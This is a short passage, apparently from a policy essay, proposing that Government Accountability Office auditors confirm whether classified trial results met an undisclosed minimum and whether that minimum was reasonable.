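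Readers would have to take the trials on trust, but auditors at the Government Accountability Office could read the full file and report publicly on whether the results met the minimum, without disclosing the results or the minimum. The office already publishes unclassified versions of some classified reports. Its confirmation would mean little if officials had set the minimum very low, at 10% for example, so the auditors would also need to comment on whether the minimum was reasonable. That is a harder judgment, and the Pentagon might well object to auditors making it.
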